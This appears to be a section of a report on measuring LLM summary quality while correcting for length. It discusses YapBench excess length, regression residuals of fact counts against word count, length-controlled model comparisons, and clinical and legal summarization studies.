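### Length beyond a minimal answer

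Another approach measures only the part of an answer that the reader didn't need. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduces YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts that need only very short answers. They include factual questions, requests for a single line of code, and messages too vague to answer, such as "help". For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. They then calculated:

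excess length = length of the model's answer − length of the minimal answer

If the model's answer is shorter than the minimal one, the excess is zero. For "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters, so a 100-character answer has an excess of 87.

Each model's score is the average of its median excess in each of the three categories. Across 76 models, scores ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the oldest models in the test, so the scores clearly don't rank general capability.

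YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, because the researchers chose questions that almost any model can answer. That is reasonable when the question is who wrote *1984*, but not when the task is to summarize a hospital record. Suppose an expert could state all 20 key facts in 200 words. Summary A would exceed that by 200 words, B by 50, C by 0 and D by 200. C would get a perfect score with fewer than half of the facts, and A would tie with D despite containing three more facts. Excess length is useful for comparing summaries that contain everything the reader needs, but none of these four does.

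Minimal answers are also much harder to define for professional work. YapBench revised or removed prompts when reviewers disagreed about the minimal answer. OmitEHR found that clinicians often disagree about which omissions matter. Removing every disputed hospital record might therefore leave few to test.

A model that pads simple answers may not pad summaries to the same degree. On YapBench, GPT-5's median excess length was 8.5 characters for factual questions but 272.5 for vague messages. If padding varies that much between short prompts, YapBench scores are a poor basis for correcting the length of legal or medical summaries.

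### Residual content

Residual content is the content a summary has above or below what its length predicts. The simplest method fits a straight line to the lengths and fact counts, then subtracts the line's prediction from each count. For the four summaries, the best-fitting line is:

expected facts = 7.83 + 1.22 × (words ÷ 100)

The last column of the table shows what happens if we remove D and fit the line again.

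| Summary | Words | Expected facts | Actual facts | Residual | Residual without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 12.7 | 14 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| B | 250 | 10.9 | 12 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| C | 150 | 9.7 | 9 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| D | 400 | 12.7 | 11 | −1.7 | |

Ranking the summaries by their residuals gives the order A, B, C, D. A summary ranks higher the more its number of facts exceeds what we would expect at its length. The comparison between A and D is the most reliable, since both have 400 words and A has three more facts.

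Whether A ranks above B depends on the slope of the line. A has two more facts than B but is 150 words longer, so it ranks higher only if the slope is less than 1.33 facts per 100 words. The slope is 1.22 with all four summaries but 1.95 without D, so removing D puts B above A although neither summary has changed. Residuals can therefore mislead when there are few summaries or when one unusual summary affects the line. They are also relative, so the best of several poor summaries can have a high residual while missing most of the record.

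Like OpenAI's length penalty, the straight line is inaccurate for very short texts. It predicts almost eight facts for an empty summary, so its prediction for C may be too high.

With only one summary from each model, we also can't tell how much of the slope comes from length and how much from differences between the models, so adjusting for the whole slope could over-correct. A better method uses many answers from each model to fit a single curve for the effect of length, shared by all models, and a separate offset for each model. The difference between two models' offsets estimates how much better one does than the other at the same length. Length-controlled win rates rely on a similar idea.

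*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* uses this method to compare pairs of vision-language models:

log-odds of a correct answer = model offset + shared length curve + effect of the benchmark

The length curve can bend, so the effect of an extra token can vary with the answer's length. The researchers convert the offsets into a difference in accuracy at equal length. The next table shows DatologyAI's advantage over five rivals in percentage points. Overlap is the share of one model's answers that fall within the middle 80% of the other's lengths.

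| Comparison | Difference in average accuracy | Difference at equal length | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 2B and Qwen3.5-2B | −3.5 | −7.0 | 48% |
| DatologyAI 2B and Qwen3-VL-2B | −1.4 | −3.9 | 89% |
| DatologyAI 2B and InternVL3-2B | +7.1 | +10.2 | 86% |
| DatologyAI 4B and Qwen3-VL-4B | −2.8 | −4.5 | 81% |
| DatologyAI 4B and InternVL3.5-4B | +3.3 | +5.7 | 53% |

The same model leads before and after the correction in all five pairs, and in the two others the researchers compared. The correction widens these five gaps, so length does not explain them. Some of the change may come from the choice of tests, because the average accuracies cover 20 tests and the corrected differences cover 18.

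The researchers excluded one pair of models because their answers differed too much in length. The median answer was 3 tokens for DatologyAI's 4B model and 626 for Qwen3.5-4B, and the overlap in length was only 2.2%. The regression can still produce an offset for such a pair, but the offset would be a guess about short answers that Qwen almost never writes.

Most of the 18 tests consist of short questions about images, and only two involve captions, so the results illustrate the method but don't show which models summarize best. The shared curve also assumes that extra length affects both models in the same way. To apply the method to hospital records, researchers would need to count key facts instead of correct answers. They would also need to compare summaries of the same record, since longer records may need longer summaries.

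### Clinical, legal and financial summaries

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 check whether rankings of frontier models on clinical, legal or financial summaries hold up after correcting for length. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) comes closest in method, but it covers summarization in general. It compares five frontier models with human writers on five datasets, normalizing output length and preventing models from judging their own summaries. Preferences changed under these controls, but the reported change combines the effects of both, so the effect of length alone is unclear. In a separate evaluation, people rated human summaries as more informative and faithful than the models' summaries, with Claude's coming closest.

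*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) graded completeness and conciseness separately on ten-point scales. The specialists deducted conciseness points when a summary was too long, repeated itself or included unnecessary information. Summaries by experts and by Claude Sonnet tied at 9.52 for conciseness. The experts scored slightly higher for completeness, 8.86 to 8.40, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Excess length therefore probably didn't affect how these two compared, but we can't tell from the grades how Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 would rank if their summaries were equally long.

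For financial summaries, there appears to be no study that rechecks a ranking of frontier models in this way.

The best evidence from law comes from *Gavel* (2026), which measured the coverage and precision of 12 models' summaries of 100 legal cases. *Gavel* found that length explained only a small part of the differences in score after controlling for model family. This makes it less likely that length alone determined the scores, but the analysis leaves out differences in length between families and doesn't rank the models at equal length.

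On the longest cases in *Gavel*, the models wrote much shorter summaries than people did. Coverage fell sharply as cases grew longer, while precision often stayed the same or improved. A length penalty would have favored these summaries for being short, even though their main fault was leaving out too much.
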